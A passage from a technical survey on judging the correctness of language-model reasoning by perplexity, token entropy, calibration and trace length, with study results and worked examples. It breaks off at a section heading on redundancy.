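For gpt-oss-20b, entropy and perplexity are also far apart, unlike in the earlier tests. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro sampled tokens at a temperature of 0.5, so the model did not always produce the most likely token. This randomness is unlikely to explain such a large gap, since most of it should average out over a response of hundreds of tokens.

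The summed score, which also reflects length, beats perplexity for every model on all three datasets. The 2,048-token limit on responses may have made the summed score look better, because a response cut off before reaching an answer would count as wrong and would tend to have a large sum.

Sampling temperature also affects AUROC. With Phi-3.5-Mini on 500 MATH problems, perplexity's AUROC rose from 0.63–0.66 at a temperature of 0.3 to 0.71–0.74 at a temperature of 1. The summed score's AUROC rose less, from 0.77–0.79 to 0.80–0.81. Each range covers three runs that differed only in random seed.

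In other tests on mathematics, mean token entropy scores in the low-to-mid 0.7s at separating right answers from wrong ones. *REWIND* (2026) reports 0.746 on MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. Average entropy there was 0.18 for correct responses and 0.37 for incorrect ones. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports 0.71 for Qwen3-14B on 500 problems from GSM8K.

That second test illustrates what such an AUROC means in practice. Qwen3-14B solved 84.4% of the problems, which leaves 78 errors. The half of its responses with the lowest entropy were 93.2% accurate and contained 17 errors. Someone who checked only the other half would find 61 of the 78 errors, compared with about 39 in a random half. Ranking the responses by length is even easier, and it worked better than ranking them by entropy.

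Zhou and colleagues tested newer reasoning models on harder problems, from GPQA-Diamond and the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. They averaged each score over many responses to a question, then compared pairs of questions that the model had answered with different accuracy. Entropy and the logarithm of the maximum token probability each showed more confidence on the question with higher accuracy in 66% of pairs. Self-certainty did so in 73%, and the gap between the most likely token and the twentieth did so in 74%, so it helped to look further down the distribution on these models. A single response would give a noisier score than these averages, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic for a user who has only one response.

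### Short factual answers

The scores can work well when the answer is short and there is no long trace to average over. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on two sets of factual questions. A confidence score based on the first token of a single response had an average AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.79 for a method that samples several responses and compares their meanings, and 0.70 for the models' own statements of confidence.

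On TruthfulQA, however, *The Alignment Tax* reports an AUROC of only 0.52 for token entropy. Right and wrong answers had nearly the same average entropy, whereas on GSM8K the average was 49% higher for wrong answers. TruthfulQA consists of questions that people often get wrong because of a popular misconception. A model that has learned the misconception can give it as high a probability as a fact, and probability scores then can't catch the error.

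### Reasoning models on medical, financial and legal questions

*How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 347,496 traces from six reasoning models, on questions in medicine, finance, law, mathematics and general reasoning. Most of the confidence estimators it compares are small models trained on graded answers, and the main results don't include plain perplexity. But the results give an idea of how hard it is to tell right answers from wrong ones, even with graded answers to train on.

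A text classifier applied to the finished trace, without using any probabilities, had the highest average AUROC, 0.672, on six datasets that the estimators had not seen in training. An estimator trained on statistics of the next-token distributions reached 0.639. This roughly indicates how much the token statistics can contribute on these tasks, even after training to combine them. Asking the reasoning models to state their confidence gave 0.603.

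The lowest average calibration error, 0.148, came from a version of the text classifier that also takes into account how the trace divides into sections. Khanmohammadi and colleagues conclude that there is a persistent trade-off between separating right answers from wrong ones and being well calibrated, but there is little evidence of it among the best-scoring methods. The classifier with the best AUROC had a calibration error of 0.160, and the one with the lowest calibration error had an AUROC of 0.670. The differences between the two are small compared with the variation between the six models. Stated confidence had by far the highest calibration error, 0.279, and one of the worst AUROCs.

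### A useful ranking can still give misleading probabilities

The probability a model gives its chosen option is easier to mistake for the chance that the answer is right than a perplexity of 1.3 is. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) tested six decision models, which choose among options and give a probability for their choice, on 1,273 questions. The probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones well, with AUROCs from 0.78 to 0.90.

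High probabilities came with different error rates in different models. Solar Decide and Kev 4B had similar AUROCs, 0.81 and 0.78. Solar Decide gave a probability of at least 0.90 to 1,017 of its answers, and 10.8% of those were wrong. Kev 4B did so for only 199 answers, and 3.0% were wrong. For the best-ranked model, JEV 1.13, the error rate for such answers was 1.7%. On these questions, a hospital using every answer with a probability of at least 0.90 would have accepted 110 wrong answers from Solar Decide and 15 from JEV 1.13.

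Probabilities can also be too low. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) tested GPT-6 Luna on specialty exam questions in Spanish and English, and it made only four errors in each language. Having a person review every answer with a probability below 0.90 would have caught seven of the eight errors, but the person would also have had to review 75 correct answers. The study doesn't report an AUROC for GPT-6 Luna on these questions because four errors are too few to estimate one. This problem will become more common as models improve and make fewer errors.

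Correcting a score's values with one model's graded answers may not correct them for another model. Althoubi trained a formula that combines six confidence signals on one family of models and applied it to others. In five of six transfers, AUROC stayed between 0.81 and 0.86, close to the 0.82 to 0.87 that each family got from its own formula. Calibration transferred much less well. The formula trained on Gemma 3 had a calibration error of 0.343 on Olmo 3, compared with 0.097 for the formula trained on Olmo 3. The scores still ranked answers usefully, but a cut-off chosen for one family would have been wrong for the other.

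These probabilities can also give a good estimate of how many answers are wrong while giving little idea of which ones. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro trained a classifier on graded answers from two benchmarks to turn a response's entropy statistics into a probability of being correct. They then averaged those probabilities over each of eight other benchmarks to estimate the model's accuracy there. The estimates were off by an average of 3 percentage points for Phi-3.5-Mini and 15 for gpt-oss-20b. The size of the error was almost unrelated to AUROC, because errors on individual responses can cancel out in an average.

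## Why a low perplexity can reflect familiar wording instead of sound reasoning

A text can be predictable to a model without being true. Phrases like "so the answer is" are easy to predict in both right and wrong solutions, and an unusual word is hard to predict even when the reasoning around it is correct.

Suppose a shop takes 25% off a $40 shirt. The table shows two invented steps towards the new price, with an invented probability for each token.

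| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step | Lopping (0.001) | off (0.95) | a (0.30) | quarter (0.60) | leaves (0.50) | 30 (0.97) |
| Wrong step | The (0.60) | new (0.50) | price (0.95) | is (0.90) | 32 (0.10) | dollars (0.90) |

The correct step has a perplexity of 4.8 and the wrong one 1.9, so choosing the step with lower perplexity would select the wrong one. Comparing only the probabilities of the numbers would select the correct step, since the correct 30 has a probability of 0.97 and the wrong 32 only 0.10. The correct step has the higher perplexity mainly because the word "Lopping" contributes 6.9 of its 9.4 nats of negative log-likelihood.

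One way to see the problem is to split the probability of a text into two factors:

probability of the text = probability of the claim × probability of the wording, given the claim

The probability that a model makes a claim is the sum of the probabilities of all the wordings that express it. Perplexity combines this probability with the probability of choosing one particular wording for the claim, and a single response isn't enough to separate the two. Sampling several responses and grouping them by meaning gives a better estimate of the claim's probability under the model. This still isn't the probability that the claim is true, because models also learn misconceptions.

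A mathematical result suggests that better training can't completely remove the gap between low perplexity and correctness. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) studies decoder-only transformers, the design behind most language models. It proves that, under certain conditions, if such a model predicts at least one sequence accurately and confidently, then another sequence has very low perplexity even though the model predicts it wrongly. This is an existence proof, so it doesn't show how often a model would meet such a sequence in practice.

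### Harmless choices of wording

The same thing happens in real traces. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a puzzle about football players who swap positions. Alice, the right midfielder, trades places with Claire, the goalkeeper. The model wrote that Claire was now the left midfielder, having given "left" a probability of 0.773 and the correct "right" only 0.222.

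Later in the same response, the model began a sentence with "At the end of the match". The word "At" had a probability of only 0.252 because "After" (0.222) and "Now" (0.173) would have worked equally well. When Wen and colleagues restarted the response from each alternative, the model reached the same conclusion. Yet "At" adds 1.38 nats to the negative log-likelihood, more than five times the 0.26 added by the mistake. Token entropy is also much higher at "At" than at "left", so it has the same weakness.

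To measure how often this matters, Wen and colleagues collected responses with reasoning errors from three models, 300 per model on competition mathematics and another 300 per model on logic puzzles. GPT-5.6 marked the first wrong step in each response, and people who checked 180 of its labels agreed with 93.9%. The researchers then tested whether a score ranked that step among the most uncertain 10% of steps, which would happen about 10% of the time by chance. Scoring each step by its least probable token found the first error in 16% to 21% of the mathematics responses, depending on the model. Averaging over the tokens in each step found it in only 10% to 16%, so for one model this was no better than chance.

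Their own method is designed to ignore harmless variation in wording. It slightly changes the embeddings, the numerical vectors that represent tokens inside the model, and measures how much the probability of each produced token changes. In the football example, a small random change lowered the probability of "left" from 0.773 to 0.696 but hardly affected "At", which went from 0.252 to 0.248. A version that chooses the change to make the response less probable found the first error in only 34% to 45% of the mathematics responses at the cut-off used. It took 0.28 seconds to check a response that took 12.8 seconds to generate, but it requires access to the model's internals.

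### Digits, words and word endings

Some kinds of token are nearly always easier to predict than others, so the average over a response also depends on which kinds of token it contains. Zhou and colleagues sorted about 6.6 billion tokens from five reasoning models by the characters in each token. In the table, the top probabilities are geometric means, and the entropies are calculated from the 20 most likely tokens.

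| Type of token | Share of tokens | Average token entropy (nats) | Average top probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-like text | 42% | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Punctuation and formatting | 23% | 0.24 | 0.89 |
| Mathematical symbols | 20% | 0.16 | 0.93 |
| Digits | 15% | 0.05 | 0.98 |

In all five models, digits had the lowest average entropy and word-like text the highest. This is probably because many digits repeat a number from the question or an earlier step, while a sentence can usually continue in several ways. The figures in the table give an average entropy of about 0.32 nats for a trace. If a tenth of the tokens were digits instead of words, the average would fall to 0.27, even if the reasoning were no better.

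Splitting words into tokens has a similar effect. For words made of two tokens, the average entropy was 0.45 nats at the first token and 0.05 at the second, because the rest of a word is usually easy to predict once the model has written the first part. A response with many such words therefore has a lower average entropy partly because of its vocabulary.

Zhou and colleagues found little benefit from leaving these easy tokens out of the score. Excluding digits and a few unclassifiable tokens raised AUROC within questions by less than 0.01 on average. Keeping only the first token of each split word or number raised it by about 0.003 at most. The mix of tokens probably doesn't differ much between attempts at the same question, so it can't explain much of the difficulty in choosing between them.

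The mix of token types matters more when comparing different questions. When Zhou and colleagues gave the four types equal weight instead of averaging over all tokens, the gap between the most likely token and the twentieth better predicted which of two questions a model answers more accurately. For Qwen3-8B, the share of pairs ordered correctly rose from 77% to 81%. Differences in the mix are also a reason not to reuse a cut-off on another kind of task, since an answer about contract law has far fewer digits than one about algebra.

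### Hiding and shuffling the reasoning steps

A confidence score that measures the quality of reasoning should depend on how each step follows from the ones before. Kim and Kim (2026) tested this in *Reasoning or Fluency?* by disrupting the connections between steps and checking whether the scores still picked good responses.

Three models, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, each wrote ten responses per question at a temperature of 0.8. The questions came from two mathematics benchmarks (MATH-500 and GSM8K), a science benchmark (GPQA-Diamond) and two logic benchmarks (LogiQA and AR-LSAT). Kim and Kim picked one of the ten responses using self-certainty, token entropy or average log-probability (equivalent to perplexity). They then recalculated the scores under four kinds of disruption and picked again:

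- **Earlier steps hidden.** The model calculates the probabilities in each step from the question and the text of that step alone.
- **Question hidden too.** The model sees only the text of the current step.
- **Steps shuffled.** The model sees the whole trace, but with its steps in random order.
- **Small evaluator.** Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, calculates the probabilities instead of the model that wrote the response.

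These are the average selection accuracies over the five benchmarks, in percent, from the paper's main tables:

| | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disruption | 51.8 | 32.0 | 32.3 |
| Earlier steps hidden | 50.0 | 29.7 | 32.1 |
| Question hidden too | 49.4 | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Steps shuffled | 50.1 | 30.1 | 34.6 |
| Small evaluator | 46.7 | 28.3 | 30.7 |

Kim and Kim conclude that the scores mainly reflect fluency within steps, and put the average loss from disruption at less than 1%. In these tables, only shuffling has a loss that small, at 0.5 percentage points on average over the three models. Hiding the earlier steps loses about 1.5 points, hiding the question as well loses 2.1, and using the small evaluator loses 3.5.

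Some individual changes are also much larger than the averages. Qwen's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond falls from 52.0% to 45.5% with earlier steps hidden and to 32.8% with the small evaluator, a loss of 38 correct answers out of 198. Llama's accuracy on MATH-500 falls from 46.2% to 39.4% with earlier steps hidden. In the averages, these losses are partly offset by AR-LSAT, where accuracy rises in ten of the twelve comparisons. But those gains may well be noise, because undisrupted accuracy on AR-LSAT is 16% to 23%, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

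### An error in the GSM8K figures

The main tables list Qwen3-8B at only 36.4% on the school word problems in GSM8K, which is hard to believe because the same model gets 95.6% on the harder MATH-500. The paper's appendix lists it at 96.5% on GSM8K when self-certainty is used to pick the response.

Kim and Kim probably scored only 500 GSM8K questions but divided by 1,319, the size of the full test set. An accuracy of 36.39% on 1,319 questions means 480 correct answers, and 480 out of 500 is 96%, which nearly matches the appendix. The same correction raises Phi to 86.2%, close to its appendix figures. But it raises Llama only to 79.4%, well below the appendix's 89%, so there may be other differences too.

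Dividing by too large a number would also make every change on GSM8K look smaller. Llama's accuracy there falls from 30.1% to 26.2% when the earlier steps are hidden. With the correction, it falls from 79.4% to 69.2%, so accuracy does seem sensitive to hiding those steps.

The two sets of tables differ on other benchmarks as well. In the appendix, Qwen's accuracy on AR-LSAT is 80% to 86% instead of 22.6%. The big loss on GPQA-Diamond with the small evaluator disappears: accuracy falls from 61.1% to 58.6% with self-certainty and stays at 56.6% with average log-probability. The appendix doesn't include the tests with hidden steps, but it gives results for each score under the other two disruptions. Averaged over the models and benchmarks, they are:

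| | Self-certainty | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| No disruption | 58.6% | 57.3% |
| Steps shuffled | 57.3% | 56.4% |
| Small evaluator | 56.2% | 55.9% |

Both sets of tables therefore show a modest average loss of roughly 0.5 to 3.5 points. No single entry in the main tables is very reliable, including the large drop on GPQA-Diamond.

### What the disruption tests can establish

A small drop in accuracy under disruption is notable only if the confidence score was useful beforehand. If choosing by confidence beats a random pick by two points, disruption that makes it no better than random lowers accuracy by only two points. Kim and Kim report a random-pick accuracy of 23.9% for Phi on GPQA-Diamond. In their main table, choosing by confidence gets 21.7% without disruption, so it had no advantage for disruption to remove. In the appendix, it gets about 29%.

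Confidence scores are generally weak at choosing between responses to the same question. The tests are good evidence that most of whatever the scores do contribute doesn't depend on the order of the steps or on a capable evaluator. They are weaker evidence that this contribution comes from fluency, because even with the earlier steps hidden, the model can still assign a higher probability to "16 × 3 = 48" than to "16 × 3 = 46". Response length, which can be related to correctness, also stays the same under all four disruptions.

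Kim and Kim tested wording more directly by having GPT-4o-mini rewrite every step of Qwen's MATH-500 responses. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points when answers were selected by self-certainty or average log-probability, and didn't change when they were selected by entropy. This is only weak evidence that the scores don't depend on wording, because Qwen's selected answers were already about 96% correct. Most of its attempts were probably right, so almost any rule would have picked a correct one. The test would be more informative on questions where right and wrong attempts are evenly mixed.

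Kim and Kim also tried to remove fluency from the score. Their contrastive score takes self-certainty for the full trace and subtracts half of the self-certainty calculated with the question and earlier steps hidden. The difference is meant to reflect how much each step depends on what came before. They report an improvement, but in their results table the contrastive score does slightly worse than plain self-certainty on all five benchmarks, averaging 57.9% against 58.6%. A score that depended more on the connections between steps should drop more when the steps are shuffled, but the contrastive score drops less, by 1.0 points against 1.3, so subtraction alone evidently doesn't separate reasoning from fluency.

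### Perplexity as a measure of fluency

*ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses perplexity to measure fluency. It proposes 18 automatic measures for judging written-out reasoning, divided into four groups. Perplexity, calculated with the older model GPT-2 Large, belongs to the "language coherence" group, which also includes a measure of grammar and is meant to show whether a chain of reasoning flows naturally. To look for logical errors, *ROSCOE* uses a separate classifier that estimates whether two statements contradict each other.

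ROSCOE has two versions of perplexity. One uses all the previous steps as context, and the other uses only the current step, much like Kim and Kim's test with the question and earlier steps hidden. Kim and Kim treated leaving out this context as a disruption, while ROSCOE uses it as an ordinary check of whether a sentence reads well.

Golovneva and colleagues compared the measures with errors that expert annotators had marked in model-written solutions to GSM8K problems. The best correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.51 among measures that compare the overall meaning of texts and 0.35 among contradiction measures. Among language coherence measures it was −0.18, which is weak and in the opposite direction. The language coherence group reached 0.52 on one set of commonsense questions, so fluency can accompany good reasoning on some tasks. That group also includes a grammar measure, so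 its results can't be attributed to perplexity alone.

### Text that the model did not write

In ROSCOE, GPT-2 Large scored solutions written by others. The probabilities a model assigns to someone else's text depend partly on how much that author's writing differs from its own, whereas the probabilities for its own response at least describe choices it made.

In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared 224 exam answers by high-school students with 224 solutions by language models to the same 14 problems. Experts marked both sets. Mao and colleagues split the passages that had lost marks, 278 by students and 328 by models, into steps. At the end of each step, they found the highest next-token probability that Qwen3-8B gave to any token in the following step. The highest value in each passage averaged 0.110 for students and 0.327 for models.

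They also calculated ordinary perplexity for each step, using three models. The last column shows the results for student steps that a language model had rewritten in the style of a textbook.

| Model used for scoring | Student steps | Model-written steps | Student steps, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.0 | 16.6 | 260.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.4 | 11.2 | 400.8 |
| InternLM3-8B | 10.6 | 6.5 | 79.6 |

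With Qwen3-8B, flawed student work has more than five times the perplexity of flawed model work. All these passages had lost marks, so correctness alone can't explain the difference. The scoring model matters just as much, since the same student steps have a perplexity of 90.0 with one model and 10.6 with another.

Mao and colleagues argue that the students' reasoning is itself unusual, because rewriting it in a standard style greatly increased its perplexity instead of lowering it. They may be right, but the rewriting also added step labels and mathematical markup. These were hard to predict because the scoring models were given only the earlier steps of the same passage, without the exam question. The increase shows how strongly presentation affects perplexity, and makes it hard to tell how much of the original gap comes from the reasoning. Some of the gap may also come from transcription,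 since software converted the students' handwriting into text and a language model corrected the result.

An author's style is therefore likely to affect the result when someone uses perplexity to check a student's homework, a colleague's proof or another model's trace. A cut-off chosen on model-written solutions would probably flag a lot of sound student work. Comparing steps by the same author, with the same scoring model, avoids part of this problem, but the harmless variation described above remains.

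Using a more capable judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Mao and colleagues asked four large models to mark model-written solutions and students' answers against the official marking scheme, and all four were less accurate on the students' work. Gemini 3 Pro matched the expert's mark exactly on 67.6% of the model-written solutions but only 37.7% of the students' answers. A second human marker checked 50 of the students' answers and gave the same mark as the first on 82% of them.

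## Choosing the attempt with the fewest steps

The fewest-steps rule keeps the attempt at a question with the fewest steps or, in another version, the fewest tokens. Counting steps avoids one weakness of perplexity, because an unusual word adds no more to the count than a common one.

### What counts as a step

Software usually cuts a trace into steps at line breaks, so the count depends on layout. Suppose Ana buys three boxes of 12 pencils, gives away 8 and shares the rest equally among four friends. A model can work out each friend's share in three lines: 3 × 12 = 36, then 36 − 8 = 28, then 28 ÷ 4 = 7. If it puts a heading above each calculation and restates each result below it, the same argument takes nine lines. Choosing the attempt with the fewest steps would favor a wrong five-line attempt over the nine-line version, but not over the three-line one.

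Counting tokens removes the dependence on line breaks, but the headings and restated results still add tokens. A second model can instead redraw the step boundaries. *CoTJudger* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) did this for 21 reasoning models on 896 questions. It cut traces at line breaks, then used GPT-5 to merge fragments and split any step that contained several actions.

Models that used similar numbers of tokens could differ widely in step count. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Thinking averaged 5,147 tokens and 13 steps per answer, while a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 5,077 tokens and 93 steps. Part of the gap may arise because some providers show only a summary of the trace. Either way, it is safest to compare step counts only between attempts by the same model with the same prompt.

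### An earlier rule that preferred more steps

Fu, Peng and colleagues recommended the opposite rule in *Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning* (2022). They gave two OpenAI models, GPT-3 and Codex, eight worked examples to imitate in the prompt. For the school word problems in GSM8K, they picked examples whose solutions averaged 9.0 lines, compared with 3.4 in the standard handwritten prompt. GPT-3's accuracy rose from 48.1% to 55.4%, and Codex's from 61.0% to 66.6%.

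They then applied the same idea to the models' answers, sampling 50 attempts per question and taking a majority vote among the K attempts with the most lines. This beat a vote among all 50 by 0.1 to 1.4 percentage points on three sets of mathematics problems. Voting among the attempts with the fewest lines was always worse than voting among all 50.

The best K was usually 30 to 40, so the rule discarded the 10 to 20 shortest attempts and kept most of the rest. This is evidence against choosing the shortest attempts, but it doesn't show that the longest attempt is best.

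GPT-3 and Codex wrote only a few lines per problem, so an attempt with unusually few lines had probably left something out. Fu and colleagues suggest that models sometimes take shortcuts based on misleading patterns. A reasoning model writes thousands of tokens, including checks and false starts, so it can often write far fewer without skipping anything the answer needs.

Line breaks alone don't explain why longer examples improved accuracy. Fu and colleagues compared two prompts that each had 72 lines of worked solutions. Accuracy on GSM8K validation problems was 58.5% with one prompt and 51.0% with the other, whose lines were half as long. Marking the steps of the first prompt with labels such as "step 1" instead of line breaks also lowered accuracy, to 52.0%.

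### The shortest of 20 attempts

The best-known evidence for choosing short attempts comes from a study of reasoning models, *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2025). Hassid and colleagues sampled 20 attempts per question from four models: Nvidia's LN-Super-49B, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and DeepSeek's R1-32B and R1-670B. The questions came from GPQA-Diamond (198 science questions) and three mathematics contests with 30 problems each: the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) of 2024 and 2025, and the February 2025 Harvard–MIT tournament (HMMT). They measured length as the number of tokens in the reasoning trace, excluding the final write-up.

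The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of a random attempt, the longest attempt and the shortest attempt. The mathematics columns give averages across the three contests.

| Model | Mathematics: random | Longest | Shortest | GPQA: random | Longest | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 47.7 | 28.9 | 63.4 | 65.1 | 57.6 | 69.1 |
| R1-32B | 55.5 | 37.8 | 60.0 | 62.5 | 57.1 | 64.7 |
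| QwQ-32B | 68.9 | 56.7 | 71.1 | 63.7 | 54.5 | 64.7 |
| R1-670B | 78.2 | 58.9 | 83.3 | 76.2 | 63.1 | 75.8 |

On mathematics, the shortest attempts had 31% to 48% fewer tokens than randomly chosen ones. For every model except LN-Super-49B, choosing the shortest attempt raised accuracy much less than choosing the longest lowered it. QwQ-32B gained 2.2 points with the shortest attempt and lost 12.2 with the longest. An unusually long attempt is therefore a strong warning sign, but an unusually short one is often only a little better than a typical attempt.

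The shortest attempt did worse than a random one in four of the 16 combinations of model and question set. The biggest loss was for QwQ-32B on AIME 2025, where accuracy fell from 72.3% to 66.7%. R1-32B on HMMT and R1-670B on AIME 2024 and GPQA each lost less than two percentage points.

Each contest has only 30 problems, so these results are noisy. QwQ-32B's loss amounts to fewer than two problems. Some of the gains are just as uncertain. R1-670B's accuracy rose from 68.2% to 83.3% on HMMT but changed by less than a point on each AIME, so almost all of its average improvement in mathematics comes from one contest. The stronger evidence for the rule is how often the result recurs. It also held on all four question sets for two smaller models, one of which, R1-7B, improved from 41.7% to 57.8% in mathematics.

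Hassid and colleagues left out attempts that were still unfinished at 32,768 tokens, which were often stuck in a loop. Counting those attempts as wrong would lower the accuracy of random and longest attempts but hardly affect the shortest, so the exclusion probably understates the advantage of picking the shortest. It also removes any attempt that would have reached the right answer with a higher limit.

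### Stopping once the first attempts finish

Choosing a short attempt can also save computation, because nobody needs to wait for the long ones. Hassid and colleagues call their method short-m@k:

1. Start k attempts at the question in parallel.
2. Stop all of them as soon as m have finished reasoning.
3. Take the most common answer among those m.
4. If answers tie, choose the tied answer with the shortest trace.

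Suppose five attempts would take 4,000, 6,000, 7,000, 12,000 and 20,000 tokens. Ordinary majority voting generates all 49,000 tokens and waits for the longest attempt. With m = 3, the method stops when the third attempt finishes at 7,000 tokens. The two unfinished attempts have also reached 7,000 by then, so the total is 31,000. With m = 1, all five attempts stop at 4,000 tokens, for a total of 20,000.

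Starting more attempts shortens the wait because one is more likely to finish early. With LN-Super-49B and nine attempts, taking the first to finish was more than 55% faster than majority voting and about equally accurate. It also reached 57% accuracy in mathematics with about 60% of the tokens that majority voting needed.

For the other three models, taking the first attempt to finish was better than majority voting only on budgets of up to 45,000 tokens per question for R1-32B, 60,000 for QwQ-32B and 100,000 for R1-670B. Voting among the first three to finish did better than ordinary majority voting at every budget in the mathematics tests. Its lead was about 2 points for QwQ-32B at 80,000 tokens and 4 points for R1-670B at 100,000. It was also 33% faster with R1-32B and five attempts.

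The method saves fewer tokens when attempts run one after another, because it can abandon an attempt only once it grows longer than all of the m shortest finished so far. If the five attempts above ran in the order 12,000, 6,000, 20,000, 4,000 and 7,000, with m = 1, the total would be 32,000 tokens instead of 20,000. Hassid and colleagues found that voting among the three shortest still beat ordinary majority voting in this setting.

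*Think in Parallel, Answer as One* (2025) describes two related variants for open-ended questions, where answers are hard to count as votes. Both average the model's logits across several traces while it writes one shared answer. One variant starts writing the answer as soon as K traces finish, and the other waits for every trace and uses the K shortest. If all traces start together and run at the same speed, both variants select the same traces, so waiting only helps when speeds or starting times differ.

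### Why hard questions still need long attempts

A preference for short attempts at one question doesn't imply that short answers are better in general. Here is an invented example with ten attempts at each of two questions:

| | Correct attempts | Wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 8, with 3,000 tokens each | 2, with 6,000 tokens each |
| Hard question | 2, with 10,000 tokens each | 8, with 14,000 tokens each |

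Choosing the shortest attempt at each question gives the correct answer to both. But limiting every attempt to 6,000 tokens would remove both correct solutions to the hard question, which are longer than any attempt at the easy one.

Pooling attempts across questions also exaggerates how well length predicts whether an individual attempt is correct. In the pooled data, correct attempts average 4,400 tokens and wrong ones 12,400, a gap of 8,000. Within each question, the gap is only 3,000 or 4,000. The rest of the pooled gap arises because harder questions lead to both longer attempts and more wrong answers.

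Hassid and colleagues found both patterns when they split the contest problems into thirds by success rate. LN-Super-49B averaged 5,700 tokens on the easiest third and 16,600 on the hardest. In the middle third, its correct attempts averaged 11,400 tokens and its wrong ones 17,100. Each third still contains problems of different difficulty, which may account for some of that gap.

Their GPQA results don't support their conclusion that correct attempts are shorter on hard questions too. In the hardest third of GPQA, correct attempts were slightly longer than wrong ones for three models and equally long for R1-670B. Many correct answers to the hardest multiple-choice questions are probably lucky guesses, and there is no reason for a lucky guess to be shorter than an unlucky one.

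Models also adjust the length of their reasoning to a problem's difficulty only imperfectly. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) reports that they don't consistently recognize how hard a problem is. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) finds that many questions that get long traces need little or no written reasoning.

### Why wrong attempts run longer

A model may write more because it has run into trouble. Hassid and colleagues looked for signs of this by counting words such as "wait", "however" and "alternatively", which often mark a change of direction. On mathematics problems, R1-32B averaged 95 of these words in its correct attempts and 352 in its wrong ones.

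Longer traces contain more of these words, so Hassid and colleagues also compared attempts of similar length. Among R1-32B attempts with 10,000 to 15,000 tokens, correct attempts averaged 171 of these words and wrong ones averaged 279. But in mathematics, R1-670B used more of them in correct attempts in six of seven length groups. The list also includes "but", which is common in ordinary prose. Backtracking may explain why some models' wrong attempts are long, but it isn't a general explanation.

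Extra reasoning can also directly cause errors when a model reaches the correct answer and then abandons it. *Thinking Past the Answer* compares normal reasoning with a version that stops each trace at the first point where its answer is correct. Stopping there works better than generating more or longer traces. This method can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the correct answer. It also gives credit for correct guesses that the model might have had good reason to doubt.

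If long traces are only a sign that the model is having difficulty, choosing a short one helps, but forcing the model to write less doesn't. If the extra reasoning causes errors, stopping the model earlier could also help. Comparing finished attempts, as Hassid and colleagues did, can't distinguish between these explanations.

### The idea of an optimal length

A third explanation is that each question has a best reasoning length for a given model. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *When More Is Less* that accuracy typically rises and then falls as the number of steps grows. The conference version adds that the best length increases with the question's difficulty and decreases with the model's capability. Wu and colleagues argue that longer reasoning is more susceptible to noise, and they prove that an optimal number of steps exists in their theoretical model.

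A simple calculation shows how such an optimum can arise. Suppose a question requires 12 units of work, divided equally among N steps, and the answer is right only if every step succeeds. Each step fails with probability 0.01 + 0.01 × s², where s is the work per step. The first term is a fixed risk of a slip, and the second makes big steps riskier. The table shows the resulting accuracy, along with two variations:

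| Number of steps | 3 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 units of work | 57% | 74% | 78% | 74% | 60% |
| 24 units of work | 4% | 33% | 54% | 62% | 55% |
| 12 units, more capable model (0.0025 × s²) | 86% | 89% | 86% | 77% | 61% |

An attempt with too few steps has to do too much in each one, while in an attempt with too many, the small risk of error in each step adds up. In the table, the best number of steps rises from 12 to 24 when the amount of work doubles, and a more capable model does best with 6.

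Experiments fit this theory. *Critical Thinking* (2025) finds that performance peaks at a certain length across ten logic and tracking tasks. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) finds that the best length for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters rises steadily from GSM8K to the hardest MATH problems. The exact form of the theory is less settled. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) objects that one account based on accumulated errors relies on specific assumptions about how error grows with difficulty. Its own derivation gives a similar prediction, that the best length is inversely proportional to how many of the task's dimensions the model can represent internally.

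If reasoning has an optimal length, choosing the attempt with the fewest steps helps when most attempts are longer than the optimum and hurts when most are shorter. That would reconcile Hassid and colleagues' results with those of Fu and colleagues, whose models wrote only a few lines.

The shortest attempt may be too short. *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using GSM8K and MATH500. It compared each attempt's length with the average length of correct attempts at the same question. On questions that a model got right 25% to 75% of the time, accuracy was highest for attempts at or slightly below that average and lower for much shorter or much longer ones. Length made little difference on easier questions, where most attempts were right, or on harder ones, where most were wrong.

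If lengths followed a normal distribution, the shortest of 20 attempts would be about 1.9 standard deviations below the mean, which could put it well below the best length. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) describes this danger by saying that a model solves a question only if its trace has at least a certain number of tokens. An attempt that skips a necessary calculation and guesses will often be the shortest, so the rule will select it.

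Sampling more attempts makes it more likely that at least one skips necessary work. If 5% of attempts do so, the chance is 23% with five attempts and 64% with 20. That may be why QwQ-32B's accuracy fell slightly with larger samples when Hassid and colleagues took the first attempt to finish. Voting among the first three offers some protection, since a single bad attempt is outvoted whenever the other two agree. Wu and colleagues propose a majority vote that takes length into account, to reduce the influence of attempts that are too short or too long.

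### Measuring redundancy instead of length

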